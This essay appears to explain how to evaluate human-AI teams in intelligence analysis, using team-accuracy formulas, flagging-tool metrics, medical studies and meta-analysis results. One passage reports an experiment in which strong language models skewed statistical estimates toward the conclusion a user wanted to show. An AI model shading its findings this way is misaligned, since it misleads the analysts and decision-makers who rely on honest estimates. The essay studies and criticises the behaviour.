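# Evaluating the decisions of human-AI teams, and not only the AI, in intelligence analysis

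## Intelligence analysis, AI assistance and the three things one can test

Intelligence analysis is the work of drawing judgements about the world from incomplete information, much of it secret, so that somebody else can decide what to do. That somebody may be a president, a minister or a general. None of them can sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missile sites, so they hand both the looking and the interpreting to an intelligence service. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, describes the arrangement as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making". (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst writing in the CIA's own journal.)

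An invented case shows what the analyst does. A foreign minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state will close its border within the month. The analyst has several hundred items that might help answer the question: intercepted phone calls, satellite pictures of the crossing points, a recruited source's account of a cabinet meeting, newspaper articles. Most are irrelevant, and some contradict each other. The source may be repeating gossip, and the neighbour may have planted an item or two to mislead. The analyst picks out what matters, considers other explanations for it (perhaps the lorries at the crossing are there for roadworks) and reaches a judgement.

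That judgement has two parts, which outsiders often confuse. The probability is how likely the analyst thinks the event is, say 70%. The confidence is how well supported the analyst thinks that figure is. An analyst can hold a 70% estimate with high confidence, because many independent sources support it, or with low confidence, because it depends on one source whom nobody can check. The finished product then goes to the minister, who decides, instead of the analyst, whether to bring diplomats home.

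Some questions are much easier to mark than others. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, separates puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that more information can settle, such as where the enemy has put its tanks. A mystery depends on human behaviour, so the analyst can only predict the answer, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. The border question falls between the two, because nobody can look up the answer today but everybody will know it in a month. Dstl adds that analysts once had too little information and now have far too much, in many forms and of doubtful truth. This is the main reason agencies want AI, since Dstl estimates that getting through everything available would take millions of analysts.

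Textbooks usually draw intelligence work as a cycle. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the six-step version of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies. Officials first plan by deciding which issues matter. Collectors gather raw material, and specialists process it into something readable. Analysts turn it into finished intelligence, the agency disseminates it to readers, and an evaluation step checks whether it was relevant, accurate, timely and free of bias. Real work is less orderly. A striking raw report may go straight to a policymaker without any analysis, and a piece of analysis may lead to a new collection request instead of a paper. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in the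 CIA's journal, proposes replacing the sequence with collection, analysis and dissemination that run at the same time. The cycle is still useful to a tester because it shows whose work follows any given output.

### What AI systems do in this work

Ish and colleagues classify AI systems by that next step, what people do with the output, rather than by the underlying technology, so their scheme still fits even though it dates from March 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. It has four functions, illustrated mostly with hypothetical examples.

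*Automated analysis* covers any system that transforms the material, or draws a conclusion from it, without a person supervising. Examples include tools that transcribe, translate and summarise intercepted communications, and language models that draft paragraphs of assessment. The term would also cover the systems that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, funded under a programme called MATERIAL. The user types a query in English, and the system finds relevant documents in other languages and summarises them in English. An analyst who cannot read the original has only the summary, so any mistake in it carries over into the analyst's understanding of events.

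*Information prioritisation* affects only what the analyst looks at first, not the material itself. The RAND example is a recommender that flags reports based on an analyst's earlier interests or ratings. Alarms, such as software that warns of intruders on a network, also count because they direct somebody's attention. Errors either waste the analyst's time on useless items or cause the analyst to miss useful ones.

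*Collection support* directs the gathering of new material, including where a camera points, where a drone flies and which lead reaches a case officer. For example, a system might use intercepted signals to steer a satellite towards a target. A bad recommendation wastes limited sensor time, much as a bad flag wastes reading time.

*Evaluation support* helps managers judge the intelligence process itself. One tool would match reports to the government's list of intelligence priorities and track which priorities collectors are neglecting. Another would score finished papers for objectivity, one of the standards American analysts must meet. Ish and colleagues point out that errors in these tools could affect which programmes an agency cuts and whom it promotes.

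One product can perform several of these functions. Ish and colleagues borrow an example from the writer Josef Gartin, an imaginary digital assistant that briefs an analyst each morning on the unstable government of "Farlandia". It gives her a base rate for no-confidence votes in similar situations, 67% over forty years, which is automated analysis. It tells her about new secret reporting on her subject, which is prioritisation. It also tells her that her personal accuracy rating has dropped three points to 47%, which is evaluation support. A single score for the whole assistant would be almost meaningless, because the analyst uses each output differently and an error in each does different harm.

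### What agencies say they use

By late 2026, real agencies were describing tools similar to Gartin's. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, gave the fullest public account in April, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. It plans to add AI "coworkers" to its analysts' software to help draft key judgements (the main conclusions of a report), edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

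Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no human was involved. Defense One's wording could also describe a report for which an officer framed the question or corrected the text, so Semafor's stronger claim deserves some caution. Semafor also gave a two-year timetable for putting AI co-workers into all of the agency's analytic platforms, and noted that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024.

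The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, stresses AI's use in handling large volumes of data. David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected analysts to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks. In RAND's terms, this is mostly information prioritisation.

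Officials at both the CIA and the NSA insist that people stay in charge. CIA director John Ratcliffe promised "smart risks" and fast adoption in a June speech, but added that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba wants AI to enhance analysts, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. ExecutiveGov quoted him as saying that the agency's use of models will always require a human to "double-, triple-check". But he was talking about compliance with the law, which does not guarantee that an output is correct.

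All this testimony comes from people with a programme to promote. The published remarks of Ellis, Imbordino and Ratcliffe covered projects, speed and purchases, and none of them gave a figure for whether analysts judge better with the tools than without. The lack of such a figure matters in practice. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how American forces prepared to act against a Chinese ship that spring.

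### The analyst, the AI and the team

The border question can show what such a figure would have to compare. An evaluator can put the question, with the same file of reports, under three conditions:

- **Human alone:** the analyst works through the reports without the AI.
- **AI alone:** the system receives the reports, and its answer stands without any analyst touching it.
- **Team:** the analyst has the reports and the AI's help, and the analyst decides.

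Developers' scores normally come from the AI-alone condition. Ish and colleagues describe the standard method as choosing metrics, running the system on examples like those it will encounter in use, and measuring how well it does. No analyst takes part in these tests, although Ratcliffe and Kosiba say they want a human-AI team.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose that analysts alone get 70 of 100 such questions right and the AI alone gets 80. The team might get 85, if the analysts catch some of the AI's mistakes and keep its right answers. It would get 80 if they simply copied the AI, and perhaps 72 if they mostly ignored it. Even 65 is possible, if they tend to overrule the AI when it is right and give way when it is wrong. The scores of 70 and 80 are compatible with all of these results. (A team on 75 would also have beaten the analysts and lost to the AI, so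 "did the tool help?" needs a stated comparison before it has an answer.)

People who know the work expect analysts to rely on AI both too much and too little. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts "may overweight them". Dstl, however, heard from analysts who felt that they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius", which suggests that they would not readily defer to it. These views are not measurements, but they are a reason to measure how much analysts rely on AI.

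An evaluator also has to choose what to measure, and the main distinction is between outcome and process. An *outcome measure* records whether a judgement proved right or a decision turned out well. A *process measure* records how somebody did the work, whatever the result. Suppose one person buys a house on impulse, without a survey, and the building turns out to be sound. Another pays for a thorough survey and reads it carefully, but two years later finds a crack that no surveyor could have foreseen. The first buyer had the better outcome, although the second followed the better process.

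For the border question, one outcome measure would compare the analyst's 70% estimate with what happened by the end of the month. Another would assess whether the minister's decision about the diplomats turned out well. These results can differ because a minister may make a bad decision despite good intelligence, or get a good result by luck despite bad intelligence. A process measure would assess whether the analyst cited sources properly and seriously considered the roadworks as an alternative explanation.

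Outcome measures and process measures both have weaknesses. A single right answer may be luck, and the outcome of a mystery about foreign policy in ten years comes too late to help anyone choosing software now. Process measures are available at once, but AI makes them harder to interpret. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup* describes AI output that imitates human reasoning with coherent explanations, confident language and structured arguments. A reviewer who gives marks for structure and clear explanation could therefore give papers higher marks after a drafting tool is introduced, even if their judgements are right no more often.

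In principle, the best test of an AI system would measure how it changes a country's security, through the assessments its output feeds and the decisions those assessments inform. Ish and colleagues conclude that this is not feasible in most cases, because it would require knowing what would have happened had policymakers chosen differently. Dstl staff met the same obstacle when they tried controlled experiments on AI support for analysts. They found the experiments less helpful than they had hoped because one rarely learns what another choice would have led to, few military personnel are free to take part, and the data may be too scarce for statistical significance. Much of the firmer evidence about people deciding with AI therefore comes from medicine, forecasting and criminal justice.

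Evaluators have to test shorter parts of that chain instead, and the AI by itself is the shortest part and the cheapest to test. When nobody reviews a translation before it reaches the reader, testing the AI covers most of what can go wrong in the translation. Testing a drafting assistant covers much less, because an analyst may accept, rewrite or discard each paragraph. Anyone who buys, approves or audits such a tool needs to know when they can learn about the decision by testing the AI, and what they must test when they can't.

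## Why an AI's own score does not predict the team's decisions

The analysts with the border questions could finish anywhere from 65 to 85 out of 100 with the same AI, one that gets 80 right by itself. A short formula shows where those teams part ways. Call the AI's accuracy *p*. Call *a* the chance that the team ends up right when the AI is right, and *r* the chance that the team ends up right when the AI is wrong. Then:

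**Team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r**

The product p × a is the share of questions on which the AI is right and the analyst keeps its answer. The product (1 − p) × r is the share on which the AI is wrong but the analyst gets the answer right. An analyst who copies every answer from the AI has a = 1 and r = 0, so the team scores 80%. The team that scored 85% might have a = 0.95 and r = 0.45, and the team that scored 65% might have a = 0.75 and r = 0.25. A developer's test of the AI alone measures p but not a or r.

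A team can therefore make worse decisions with a better AI. Suppose that p is 0.80, a is 0.95 and r is 0.60. The team is then right 88% of the time (0.76 + 0.12). Now suppose the agency buys a model that is right 90% of the time. The analysts notice that it is rarely wrong and stop opening the original reports, so r falls to 0.10 while a stays at 0.95. The team is now right 86.5% of the time (0.855 + 0.01), which is 1.5 points lower even though the AI is 10 points more accurate. To get back to 88%, the analysts would have to correct a quarter of the new model's errors.

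As the AI becomes more accurate, it also becomes harder for the team to beat it. The team beats the AI only if it corrects more wrong answers than it changes right answers to wrong ones, that is, if (1 − p) × r > p × (1 − a). Suppose analysts change one right answer in twenty to a wrong one (a = 0.95). If the AI is 80% accurate, they must correct more than 20% of its errors to beat it. At 90% accuracy they must correct more than 45%, and at 95% accuracy more than 95%.

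Medical studies provide real values of a and r. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects the counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. In a study of spinal X-rays, the AI was right 78% of the time and the doctors' first diagnoses 79%. The counts give an a of 89% and an r of 86%, and the final diagnoses were right 88% of the time. In a study of bleeding risk in endoscopy videos, a simulated AI was right more often, 83% of the time, but a was only 84% and r only 49%. The final diagnoses were right 78% of the time, which was better than the doctors' first diagnoses (73%) but worse than the AI alone.

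These were different tasks and different doctors, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic but cannot show that a stronger AI causes a weaker team. Campagner and colleagues do suspect such an effect, which they call the "dominance trap", where a much better AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their evidence is that four of the seven teams failed to beat the better of the two partners, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. The counts from the bleeding study also fit a different explanation. The doctors ended up right on 414 of the cases that the AI got wrong but wrong on 702 that it got right, mostly because they stuck to their own first answer, so they would have been right more often if they had always copied the AI.

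### A flag is worth only as much as the time to look at it

When an AI tool selects what an analyst reads, its score can leave out how much the analyst has time to read. Ish and colleagues imagine an imagery analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are useful, and has time to look at 100. If she picks at random, she finds one useful image every ten days on average.

Two AI systems could flag images for her. System 1 flags 62% of the useful images (its recall) and leaves 98% of the useless ones unflagged (its specificity). System 2 has a recall of 10% and a specificity of 99%. System 2 has the higher accuracy, which is the share of all images sorted correctly, at 99% compared with 98% for System 1. Yet the analyst finds three useful images a day with System 1 and only one with System 2.

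The difference comes from precision, the share of flagged images that are useful. System 1 flags about 6 of the 10 useful images and 2% of the 9,990 useless ones, or about 200. Only 3% of its flagged images are therefore useful, so an analyst who checks 100 of them finds about 3 useful images. System 2 flags 1 useful image and 100 useless ones, so checking 100 yields about 1. Accuracy hides this difference because it mostly measures how often a system ignores useless images, which are so common that a system that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

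System 1 has higher recall and precision than System 2, so it performs better however many images the analyst can review. The choice is harder when one system has better recall and the other has better precision. The table adds an invented System 3, which flags few images (recall 40%, specificity 99.9%), and shows the results of the same model for all three systems.

| System | Accuracy | Useful images flagged | Useless images flagged | Precision | Found in 100 looks | Found in 200 looks |
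|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 98.0% | 6.2 | 200 | 3% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| System 2 | 98.9% | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| System 3 (invented) | 99.8% | 4 | 10 | 29% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Flags nothing | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | none | 0.1 | 0.2 |

System 3 leads System 1 by 4 finds to 3 with 100 looks, but System 1 leads by 6 to 4 with 200. This is because System 3 flags only 14 images, and the analyst spends her remaining looks on unflagged ones. If the agency hired a second analyst, it should therefore buy System 1 instead of System 3, even though neither system would have changed.

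The team's results depend on the AI tool's settings as well as the tool itself. Many of these tools score each item and flag everything above a threshold, which the agency can adjust. Ish and colleagues show that, under a fairly mild condition, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analyst can review. They also trained a small classifier to show the effect of a bad threshold. When the analyst could review 40% of the items, the share of useful items found ranged from 40% to nearly 100%, depending only on the threshold.

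Ish and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes some simplifications. It assumes that every item takes the same time to review, that each item is either useful or useless, and that the analyst can't tell at a glance which items are useful. The model also assumes that she recognises every useful image she looks at, although a real analyst can mistake a missile launcher for a lorry. It therefore adjusts the AI's score for the analyst's time but not for her judgement.

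### Getting the question in and the answer out

A person using a chatbot has to describe the problem and then interpret the reply, and the right answer can be lost at either step. The clearest measurement of this comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about someone with symptoms at home. Participants chose what care to seek, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

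The study randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers pasted the scenario directly into the models, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Augmentation was therefore negative on that task, since people did worse with the AI than without it.

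Bean and colleagues traced the loss through the transcripts. The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of runs when working alone, but in only 66% to 73% when conversing with users. One reason was that users left out information. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

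Users also left some relevant conditions out of their final answers after the models had mentioned them. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate than the suggestions they chose from, with 38.7% of the listed conditions correct.

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper substitutes for testing with 1,298 people. They first scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and how hard a scenario was for them bore no relation to how hard it was for people. Testing with simulated analysts might be misleading in the same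 way.

Unlike members of the public asking about a headache, intelligence analysts know their subject, and they can often give the AI the whole file instead of a summary from memory. That should reduce the first loss, of information that never reaches the AI, but it won't help when the crucial fact is in the analyst's head or on a network the AI can't access. An analyst with four plausible explanations of the lorries at the border also still has to choose one.

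### Experts who count the same evidence twice

Experts can also have trouble choosing when to rely on an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's probability for each possible problem, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under every condition, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

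The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. On average, showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy at all. The clinical history did help, and the AI had never seen it, so the radiologists had something of their own to contribute. ("Accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.)

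The radiologists hadn't ignored the AI, since their estimates moved towards it. They became more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was unsure, and those effects cancelled out. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

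**Final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from one's own reading)**

A perfect reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own (b = d = 1), and counts as "evidence from the AI" only what the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading (b was smaller than d). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

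Suppose a radiologist initially thinks pneumonia is as likely as not, then sees a shadow and raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI also gives 70%, because of the same shadow. If the AI has found no other evidence, the probability should stay at 70%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds to get 49 to 9 and reporting 84%.

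Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who only underweight the AI's prediction are still better off with it than without it, though they gain less than they could. People who double-count the information they share with the AI can end up worse off than if they had never seen the prediction. Analysts already know this problem from cases where two reports turn out to come from one source. Much the same happens when an AI has read the same cables as the analyst and agrees with her, though its agreement may feel like a second opinion.

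This also affects which AI to build. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring suggests training AI tools to concentrate on information that the human is not already using. Such a tool might score lower by itself than one trained on everything but help the team more, so choosing between AIs by their own scores could mean rejecting the more useful one.

### Answers that lean towards the person asking

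So far p has been a fixed number that people use well or badly, but the user of a language model can also change p. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, made up hospital prices from before and after a merger so that they would know the merger's true effect on prices. Prices rose by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and did not rise in the other three, for an average increase of 4.17% by the end of the period. The researchers gave the data to fourteen models that could run their own statistical code.

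Only the request changed. In the neutral version, the user wanted to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the others, the user wanted to "show" either that they do or that they do not. Allen and Peterson repeated each request 15 or 30 times per model and ran everything again with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 answers in all.

The strongest models generally gave bigger estimates to users who wanted to show a rise and smaller ones to users who wanted to show no rise. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often shifted most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user hoped for no effect.

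It hardly matters to an evaluator whether "I want to show" is an instruction to argue a case, because the user ends up with a distorted estimate either way. Allen and Peterson argue that even then, a helpful assistant could present the findings favorably and leave the estimate alone. A more serious limit is that no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many users would have noticed the distortion.

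The danger for a team is that the AI errs in the same direction as the analyst. An analyst who already believes that the lorries are there for roadworks may ask the AI to help her show it. If it does, its answer is no longer a check on hers, and she is unlikely to catch an error that she shares. Both p and r then fall, and a test with neutral questions would not detect either change.

### What newer models have changed

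Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and the radiologists' AI was an image classifier from 2019. Today's models are far stronger, but the medical trial suggests that more knowledge alone would not have helped much. The models by themselves could already name a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, leaving about five points to gain, but people using them did so about sixty points less often. A newer model might close part of that gap by asking users better questions. A test that gives the model the complete scenario would not detect that improvement, just as it did not detect the original failure.

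Among the fourteen models Allen and Peterson tested in the price experiment, newer ones tended to be more accurate under the neutral request but also to give way more under pressure. This trend is based on few models, and the newest is about a year old.

The most direct estimate of how a stronger AI affects a team comes from fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements were true with the help of a probability from GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people made less effort, but they were less accurate than if they had simply followed it. This was mainly because they trusted their own information too much, whereas the radiologists had trusted the AI too little. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability on those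 remaining cases added almost nothing.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers calculate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. People would still get a substantial share of the cases, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. But the best possible combination of human and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

Nobody ran that experiment with new participants. The estimate takes people's accuracy at each probability the old model displayed and applies it to the new model's probabilities. It therefore assumes that people would treat a "90%" from GPT-5.6 Sol exactly as they treated one from GPT-4o. They might well trust it more, or check it less. Fact-checking also favors the AI, because the answers are public. An analyst with a secret report that the model has never seen has more to add.

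The formula leads to the same place. As p approaches 1, the AI makes hardly any errors to put right, and the team's accuracy comes to depend almost entirely on a. Suppose that an AI is right 98% of the time and analysts spoil one in twenty of its right answers. Even if they caught every one of its mistakes, the team would reach only 95.1%. For an agency with a very strong model, wrongly overruling it can thus cost more accuracy than wrongly believing it. (Accuracy does count every error as equal. If the remaining 2% includes the planted report that starts a war, the agency will want people looking for it anyway.)

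### When to test the AI by itself

If no human reviews the output, as with a translation that goes straight to its reader, a = 1 and r = 0, so the formula reduces to p. The AI's own score is then the right measure, at least for that step. When an unsupervised system writes whole reports, Ish and colleagues propose grading them by the standards that already apply to human analysts.

The AI still has to be tested on enough material like the agency's own. Ish and colleagues describe a tank detector that gets 72 of 100 test images right, although its accuracy over millions of images would be 67.5%. Testing on more images would correct that error, but it wouldn't help if the enemy introduced a new model of tank after the test.

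Establishing whether anyone reviews the output is harder. An official procedure may require an analyst to approve each translation, but the analyst may approve them all without reading them. In that case the AI's score accurately describes the result, but the agency has to watch the analyst work to know that.

Testing the AI alone also makes sense as a first filter, because analysts' time is expensive and a computer can run the cases overnight. Before interpreting their trial, Bean and colleagues ran each AI model 60 times on each scenario to check that it could provide something useful. For a tool that flags items, the minimum requirement in Ish and colleagues' model is that it flags a larger share of the useful items than of the useless ones. Otherwise, the analyst might as well pick at random.

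That bar is rightly low. Requiring an AI to outperform people before they work with it would have ruled out the AI in the spinal X-ray study. It was one percentage point less accurate than the doctors, but their accuracy rose from 79% to 88% when they used it.

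## Choosing what to compare the team with

A team that answers 88% of its questions correctly has done well or badly depending on what the agency could have had instead. Two subtractions cover the main alternatives:

**Augmentation = team − human alone**

**Synergy = team − the better of human alone and AI alone**

Many papers call synergy "complementarity". Suppose that analysts without any AI get 75% of the border questions right in the earlier example of two teams, one before and one after the agency bought a stronger AI.

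| | With the weaker AI | With the stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75% | 75% |
| AI alone | 80% | 90% |
| Team | 88% | 86.5% |
| Augmentation | +13 points | +11.5 points |
| Synergy | +8 points | −3.5 points |

With the weaker AI, the team scores higher than either the analysts or the AI alone. With the stronger AI, the analysts still score far higher than they would unaided, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that improvement. But the agency would score 3.5 points higher than the team by using the AI's answers unchanged.

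When a score measures error, lower is better, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, defines synergy as the smaller of the two partners' average errors minus the team's average error. For the first team, this is 20 − 12, or 8 points again.

Ferrario also sets a stricter benchmark, which takes the better of the two answers on every question. The first team corrected 12 of the AI's 20 errors in every 100 questions. Suppose the analysts would have got those 12 right unaided, and none of the other 8. Then at least one partner was right on 92 questions, and a team that always picked the better answer would have scored 92%. The real team scored 88% because it also overturned four of the AI's right answers. Ferrario proves that a team can never beat this benchmark if it only chooses between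 its members' answers, so the benchmark works better as an upper limit than as a pass mark. In this example, choosing better could add at most four percentage points.

Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also makes the baseline slightly too high. If the analysts and the AI are both truly right 80% of the time and each answers 100 questions, one will usually score higher by chance. The higher score will average about 82% if their errors are independent, so a team that is exactly as good as its members will seem about two points worse on average. Reporting the team's difference from each partner separately avoids this.

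### Leaving out a condition

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that many studies measure only augmentation, which they think is reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But an evaluator who tests analysts only with and without the AI would see gains of 13 and 11.5 points in the example, and could not tell that the second team does worse than its AI alone.

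Managers may be tempted to skip the human-alone condition because they think they already know how good their analysts are. Suppose the analysts would score 90% by themselves, the AI scores 80% alone, and the team scores 88%. Adding the AI has lowered the analysts' score by two points, and the agency has also paid for the licence. Without the human-alone score, the agency would see only that the team did better than the AI, and could mistake that for a success.

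Microsoft's diagnosis study of October 2026 reported scores for its AI system and for physicians, but none for physicians using the system, so a hospital can't tell from these scores how well its doctors would do with it. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it solved 83% of a set of very hard published cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A hospital study in Boston is to follow, but Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) describes its purpose as comparing the system's recommendations with those of physicians, which would still leave out physicians who have read the system's recommendations.

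### Baselines an agency could really choose

Analysts already have search engines, translation software and colleagues, so comparing the team with a human who has none of these is unrealistic. In the Microsoft study, general physicians without reference materials solved 22% of the hard cases and those with textbooks and internet search solved 36%, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The AI's lead was therefore 61 percentage points over the first group and 47 over the second. 박 also reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or to several doctors working together.

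The objection applies to intelligence too. An agency that wouldn't leave an important question to one analyst should compare the AI-assisted analyst with two analysts who confer. If such a pair gets 82% of the border questions right, the first team's advantage is 6 points instead of 13, and the agency can weigh those 6 points against the difference in cost between the software and a second salary.

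Another baseline, which takes almost no extra work, is the average of the AI's probability and the one the analyst writes down before seeing it. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of the border closing at 60% and the AI puts it at 90%, making the average 75%. An evaluator can score each estimate by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the border closes, 0 if it stays open). If the border closes, the errors are 0.16 for the analyst, 0.01 for the AI and 0.0625 for the average. If it stays open, they are 0.36, 0.81 and 0.5625.

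Either way, the average's error is 0.0225 below the midpoint of the other two errors. This difference is the square of half the gap between the two probabilities (0.15 × 0.15), and the same rule holds for any pair of estimates. Averaging is therefore at least as good as picking one partner at random. It beats the better partner only if the two tend to be wrong about different things and neither is much worse than the other.

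Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that synergy is well documented in work that combines independent human and AI judgements statistically. A team whose analysts read and discuss the AI's advice should therefore have to be more accurate than a statistical combination of the analysts' and the AI's independent judgements. If it isn't, reading and discussing the advice has added no accuracy.

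### Why "as good as a human" is a poor standard

Buyers often ask whether the AI performs as well as a person. Ish and colleagues accept human-level performance as a minimum standard when software takes over a task that people already do. For example, an AI that scores reports for objectivity passes if it predicts the majority opinion of human reviewers at least as well as the average reviewer does. The agency then accepts roughly the same error rate as before. But the test doesn't measure any benefit of the system beyond the labour it saves.

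The standard can also be too strict. A system that flags useful images must have both higher recall and higher specificity than people to be better than them regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. A system that finds many more missile launchers but raises a few more false alarms would not meet this standard, although most agencies would want it.

People and software can also have the same error rate while making different errors. In an example from Ish and colleagues, people struggle to spot vehicles in badly lit images, while the software struggles with crowded ones. An agency that mostly cares about convoys moving at night needs separate scores for dark images.

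A team can benefit when its analysts and its AI make different errors. Suppose the analysts and the AI each get 75 of 100 questions right. If they miss the same 25, choosing between their answers can never yield more than 75 correct answers. If they miss entirely different questions, a team that always chose the right answer would get all 100. The AI is as accurate as the analysts in both cases, but choosing between their answers can improve on the analysts' score only in the second.

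Finally, an AI with the same error rate as human reviewers can do more harm if the agency expands the task. Suppose reviewers read a sample of 200 reports and wrongly mark down 5% of the objective ones. If all 200 are objective, 10 analysts have a grievance. At the same error rate, an AI that reads 10,000 objective reports would leave 500 analysts with one. Ish and colleagues point out that the office handling appeals would need more staff and would make mistakes of its own. They add that people doing a task learn things that help them in other work, and an agency loses that knowledge when it automates the task.

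### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues assembled the largest collection of three-way comparisons. They registered their plan in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and yielded 370 measured effects. Few of the systems resembled today's chatbots. About 85% of the effects came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

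The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If the typical spread is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
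| Synergy, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did clearly better with an AI than without one, but on average the teams did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The same experiments can therefore look encouraging or discouraging, depending on the comparison.

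The result for creative tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing includes routine parts that the AI can fill in while the person supplies the ideas. In the decision experiments, the person and the AI usually each worked out a complete answer, and the person had to choose between them. An assistant that drafts paragraphs may therefore do better by this measure than one that gives a probability, but a well-written paragraph can still contain a wrong judgement.

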